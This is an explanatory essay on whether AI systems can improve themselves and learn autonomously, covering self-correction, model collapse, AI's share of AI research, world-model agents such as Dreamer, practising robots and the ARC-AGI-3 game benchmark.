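Huang and colleagues found that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In the *Mirror Loop* study, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. When the models got a single outside check in the third round, the amount rose again, which suggests that they had stopped making substantial changes too early. Without that rise, the fall could have meant only that the answers had settled.

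Other results count against a strict version of the claim. Acikgoz and colleagues' model became more accurate using examples it had written itself, without access to the right answers. Chen and colleagues describe a method that improves code generation by training a model on its own samples without checking whether the code works. An unchecked loop can apparently help when the model already has the ability and only needs to use it more consistently. It is less clear how far such gains can go.

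Training can fail even when the check is reliable. In one study of training on code, the checking program graded answers correctly, but the model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

### Training on a model's own output

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can lose rare information from the original data. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 describes an unusual kind of bridge closure, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the closure. If so, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn about it, and neither can any later model. If each model in turn writes 1,000 documents for the next, there is about a 73% chance that the closure has disappeared after five rounds.

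In a *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lost the rare parts of the data distribution and degenerated. This effect is called model collapse. Theoretical work also predicts decline if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero.

The main contrary evidence comes from systems that keep some of the original data. Yang trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, such as a coding tutorial based on a research paper, and then pretrained a model on the old and new documents together. No stronger model supplied any of the text. The baseline was a model trained for just as long on repeats of the original documents. On question answering, the synthetic documents gave a 3-billion-weight model about 43% of the improvement it would have got from 20 times as much original text, and a 6-billion-weight model about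 58%.

These findings are compatible, because Yang's models still trained on the original documents. In the bridge example, keeping the original 1,000 documents in every round would guarantee that the closure never disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside data degrade, but that no practical system has to run without it. Nobody has yet worked out the minimum amount of outside data needed.

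Self-play can also narrow the range of problems. A model rewarded for setting suitable problems may settle on a few types that reliably earn the reward. The model that solves them then improves at a shrinking part of the subject.

### From EURISKO to research judgement

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could write, test and change its own problem-solving rules, which it stored as code. This made it look like a self-improving system, but as Ren and colleagues recount, Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

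The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence that, in some fields, a program can now judge whether a change is an improvement, since an automatic test scored every version. People chose the test. Benchmarks make this practical for coding, where the same test can score thousands of changes. It is much harder for research, where the main difficulty may be deciding what to work on.

Current models are unreliable judges of research plans. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models consistently overrated the proposals' soundness compared with expert reviewers.

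Yang's thesis tests a way round this, in which a model proposes ideas for training other models and a second system runs them as experiments. Each idea gets a measured result, so nobody has to judge it in advance. When the researchers used these results as rewards for further training, the average idea improved but the best one didn't. This is a serious limitation because one excellent idea can contribute more to research than a hundred decent ones.

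A fixed measure of success can also go out of date. If a delivery company's customers start to care more about punctuality than speed, a system that scores itself on speed will keep reporting progress. Someone has to notice that the goal has changed, because the system's scores don't show it.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, and most figures on this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic states that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the progress came from Claude, because an engineer may spend a day deciding on ten lines and then accept a thousand routine ones in a minute.

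A more relevant measure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so it may reflect those models' systematic errors.

Even so, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If that figure were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). OpenAI's figures on unaided research tasks also suggest that AI contributes only part of the work.

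Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model to the same standard. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ȧ is the rate at which A is increasing, and C is the capability of AI models. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates if

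ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. If the total is 0.5, doubling A multiplies Ȧ by only 1.41, so the percentage growth rate falls. The growth rate rises if the total is 1.2, because doubling A then multiplies Ȧ by 2.3.

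To apply this, they measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would have to quadruple, but at 9% a point it would rise about 2.4-fold.

The estimate depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty in both their data and their model vast. They also see evidence that the feedback has strengthened recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the feedback could weaken again if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments or models remained poor at choosing what to study.

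An acceleration could also be narrow, with models becoming much better at making AI training efficient but improving more slowly at other work. The index of research productivity would then rise long before most people noticed any difference. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on estimates as rough as the 9%.

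## Whether one system can predict, act and learn together

In current AI, prediction, action and learning usually happen in separate systems or at separate stages of one system's development. Dupoux and colleagues see this as an important difference between AI and a child, who can learn about a toy by watching it and trying it out in the same afternoon.

### The argument that AI systems don't learn

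They argue that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that real environments keep changing, so human experts have to do the learning. They conclude that current AI does not learn autonomously.

One objection to the first premise is that models adapt to what is in their input. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this and also cite systems that train briefly during use. They call these adaptations minor variations on a rigid system, and point out that a child learns a whole language during what an engineer would call deployment. That comparison is fair over years but less convincing over an hour. They were writing in March 2026, and by September a language model with fixed weights could work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than a typical person. The premise therefore holds only if learning must last beyond the session.

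Dupoux and colleagues argue that developers can't get around the second premise by collecting more data, because rare cases never run out and the world keeps changing after data collection ends. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, after hundreds of millions of miles, supports their argument. But a frozen policy with a memory can handle familiar changes, so the argument depends on new kinds of change, and they don't estimate how common those are.

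The third premise is mostly true, although models now do part of the engineers' work, as Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its research suggest. A better objection is to the standard, because people would still build the training environments and write the measure of success in the design that Dupoux and colleagues propose. They would do this before the system went into use instead of at every retraining, so the design differs from current practice in degree.

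### Systems A, B and M

The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, predicting hidden or future parts of its input, as V-JEPA 2 does with video. It works well with large datasets, but it can't choose what to observe and has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting towards a goal and adjusting to the results. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs a huge number of attempts to learn something simple.

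System A and System B can each make up for the other's weakness. System B can use System A's predictions to try out actions without performing them, and the errors in those predictions can serve as a reward for exploring. System B's actions can also produce informative data for System A, as when a robot drives round a parked van to see what is behind it.

System M controls the other two. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or battery charge, and determines which parts should be acting, learning or replaying memories. It doesn't process images or motor commands. If the delivery robot predicts an open road but meets the barrier, the prediction error jumps, and System M might interrupt routine driving, start a search for other routes and save the images for training. At night it could disconnect the motors and let the robot practise on stored and imagined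 trips. Dupoux and colleagues compare this with how the brains of sleeping rodents replay recent experiences at high speed.

In current systems, engineers do System M's job. Dupoux and colleagues propose fixing System M's rules for a system's whole life, like an instinct, and finding good rules through a search modelled on evolution. The search would create many agents with different starting settings, run each through a complete simulated life and keep the settings that produced the best learners. But each life yields only one result, and they expect to need millions. If each life lasted a simulated year and the simulator ran 1,000 times faster than real time, one machine would take 1,000 years to simulate a million lives.

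They present the design as a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is "probably decades away". They give no calculation for that forecast. They acknowledge that some systems, such as Dreamer, already combine observation and action in games.

### How Dreamer learns by imagining

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. A new Dreamer agent acts more or less at random and stores each image, action and reward in a replay buffer. The algorithm then trains a world model on sequences from the buffer. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the model's summary of a situation as a running memory of earlier events plus a set of randomly drawn categories, which allow for more than one possible outcome. The model uses a summary and an action to predict the next summary, the reward and whether the episode continues.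 *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that a decoder must also reconstruct the image from the summary, which forces the summary to retain what the image shows.

The system next practises inside the world model, which generates an imagined sequence of events from a stored situation. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor favour actions with higher estimated reward. This practice requires no contact with the real environment, so a few minutes of driving could supply hours of imagined trips. The system then uses the improved actor in the real environment, adds the new experience to the buffer and repeats the cycle.

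This loop contains all three capabilities. If the near bridge closed, images of the barrier would enter the buffer, the world model would learn to predict the barrier, and the actor would learn from the model's predictions to take the far bridge. The buffer would also contain months of successful crossings, which help the robot retain old skills but would slow the adjustment unless something in its input showed which records were out of date.

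*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, an algorithm that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with a reward for each of 12 items, the last of which was the diamond. But each task had its own newly trained network, so no single agent could do all of them. The paper leaves building one world model for many domains to later research. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally, possibly because its memory doesn't reach back far enough.

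An earlier version of the algorithm had already worked outside simulators. In the DayDreamer trials of 2022, a four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without resets. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the push or get back up. Robot arms in the same trials learned to move objects using camera images. The trials are strong evidence that one system can predict, act and learn at the same time. However, each robot learned only a narrow skill from scratch, guided by a reward that engineers had written, and the runs were too short to show whether the networks would eventually lose the ability to learn.

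Dreamer 4, from 2025, has a more powerful world model but does not learn from the results of its own actions in the real environment. It learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft and then practises only inside its world model. It obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, without having played the real game during training. This approach suits robots that could do damage while learning by trial and error, but such a robot would not learn from a new obstacle until someone added recordings of the obstacle and trained the model again.

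### Robots that practise a task

A robot that starts with broad knowledge has less to learn from practice than DayDreamer's robots did. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to π0.5 that first trains on many robots and tasks, then improves at particular jobs by attempting them.

After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. These predictions make it possible to grade individual movements. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 30. The robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations:

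advantage = −50 + (−30) − (−100) = 20

The −50 comes from subtracting one point for each step taken, and the other two terms are the new and old predictions. During training, movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. Movements an expert made after taking over the controls always get the positive label. After training, the robot receives the positive label as part of its input, so it produces the kind of movement that went with good progress.

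This practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The amount of human correction differed between tasks. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts with no corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. For assembling boxes, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an expert could step in. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Practice without corrections can therefore remove a specific fault, provided that someone judges the results.

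Amin and colleagues state that the system is not fully autonomous, because people supply the judgements, interventions and resets. The robot also learns in batches. In each round, engineers return to the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected for the task so far, which helps prevent the model from drifting. π∗0.6 predicts progress towards success but not the next state of the scene, so it has no world model like Dreamer's.

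A newer benchmark lets models practice without changing their weights. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the benchmark, which the analysis company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced unfamiliar rooms.

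GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched eight days earlier, had the best score, 71.0 out of 100, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. They persistently had trouble grasping objects, which fits the view that written notes are better at storing facts than physical skills.

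Poor control software could also be part of the explanation. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control tools raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10, with no change to the model. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing autonomous learning by comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a similar test. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It gets no instructions and must discover what the objects do, how its actions affect them and what counts as winning.

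The score depends on both success and the number of moves, and later levels count for more. Each level's score is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the agent's moves. If the baseline is 10 moves, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An agent that tried everything would score badly even if it eventually won.

A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level, so the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that everyone can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

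When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (the scaffold that all models share) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
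|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they completed.

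### Where the ability lies

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 grids. The model could write notes in its replies, but it had to infer from them why it had made its earlier moves.

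OpenAI's experiment supports its claim that the harness lowered scores, although the company benefits from that explanation. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's results suggest that the history itself matters a great deal. With no reasoning effort, Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%.

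Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol, contrary to the headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article is right that many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. But Astra still scored 62.7% with that harness. With better memory for both, Astra scored far higher on the harder private games than Sol did on the public ones. The ability to infer rules seems to come from the weights, while the harness determines how much of what the model infers is still available later.

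A harness can also include a solution worked out by a person. In early tests, a handmade harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation therefore banned such harnesses from its official ranking. This is less of a concern with the adapter, because its memory features were not designed for particular games.

Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's usual colour codes without being given them. Developers could similarly have generated thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such training but doesn't remove it. Marcus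 (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's use of symbolic world models impressive, but says the key unanswered question is how robust they are.

### How much of the problem the games cover

ARC-AGI-3 tests perception only lightly, because the models get each grid as text, with far fewer values than a small photograph and no shadows or blur. Even so, the spatial format may have accounted for much of the early difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it had scored only 0.40% on the private grid games in March. The text versions were not exact copies, and clearing a level doesn't require the efficiency that ARC-AGI-3 rewards. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because the handmade harness worked with the same grids, but that harness may have helped the model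 interpret them.

The games also leave out much of what makes real change hard to predict. Nothing happens until the agent moves, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The agent therefore has to predict the results of its own actions under unfamiliar rules, but it never has to react in time to a pedestrian or estimate the chance that a bridge will close.

Within those limits, Astra did things that Dupoux and colleagues consider missing from current AI, such as choosing its own data and monitoring its own performance. Given tools for running code but no instructions for playing, it explored a maze game, wrote a program for finding routes, and added others to handle combat and moving guards as it encountered them. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This is a small version of System M's role.

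However, the learning ends with the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries the model's notes "throughout the environment", and each environment is one game. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a game's levels share rules while adding new ones, so an agent has to use what it learned on earlier levels. Nothing in this procedure carries the notes to the next game, and the model's weights do not change.

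A different scaffold could keep a model's notes between games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) states that the benchmark doesn't specify how an agent should manage its memory. To test lasting learning directly, researchers could have a model play 50 games in a row, with and without its notes from earlier games, and compare how many moves it needed in the last game. If the notes saved moves in a game with different rules, the model would have learned something general about exploring.

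The table compares the systems by what each did in its reported trials. Learning counts here only if it came from the system's own experience.

| System | Prediction | Action from sensory input | Learning from experience | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | World model | Yes, in games and simulators | Yes, with a new network for each task | Rewards and a simulator that resets |
| DayDreamer | World model | Yes, on real robots | Yes, in narrow skills over short runs | Rewards and choice of task |
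| Dreamer 4 | World model | Yes, from Minecraft's screen | No, only from recordings and imagined play | Recordings of people playing |
| π∗0.6 | Time until success, but not the next scene | Yes, on real robots | Yes, through retraining in batches | Demonstrations, judgements, resets and some corrections |
| GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 | Rules worked out during the game | Simple grids supplied as text | Yes, until the game ends | A prepared harness, but no help during play |
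| GPT-6.2 Astra as a humanoid's controller | Not measured separately | Yes, in a simulator | Saved instructions from five practice runs | A balance controller and organized practice |
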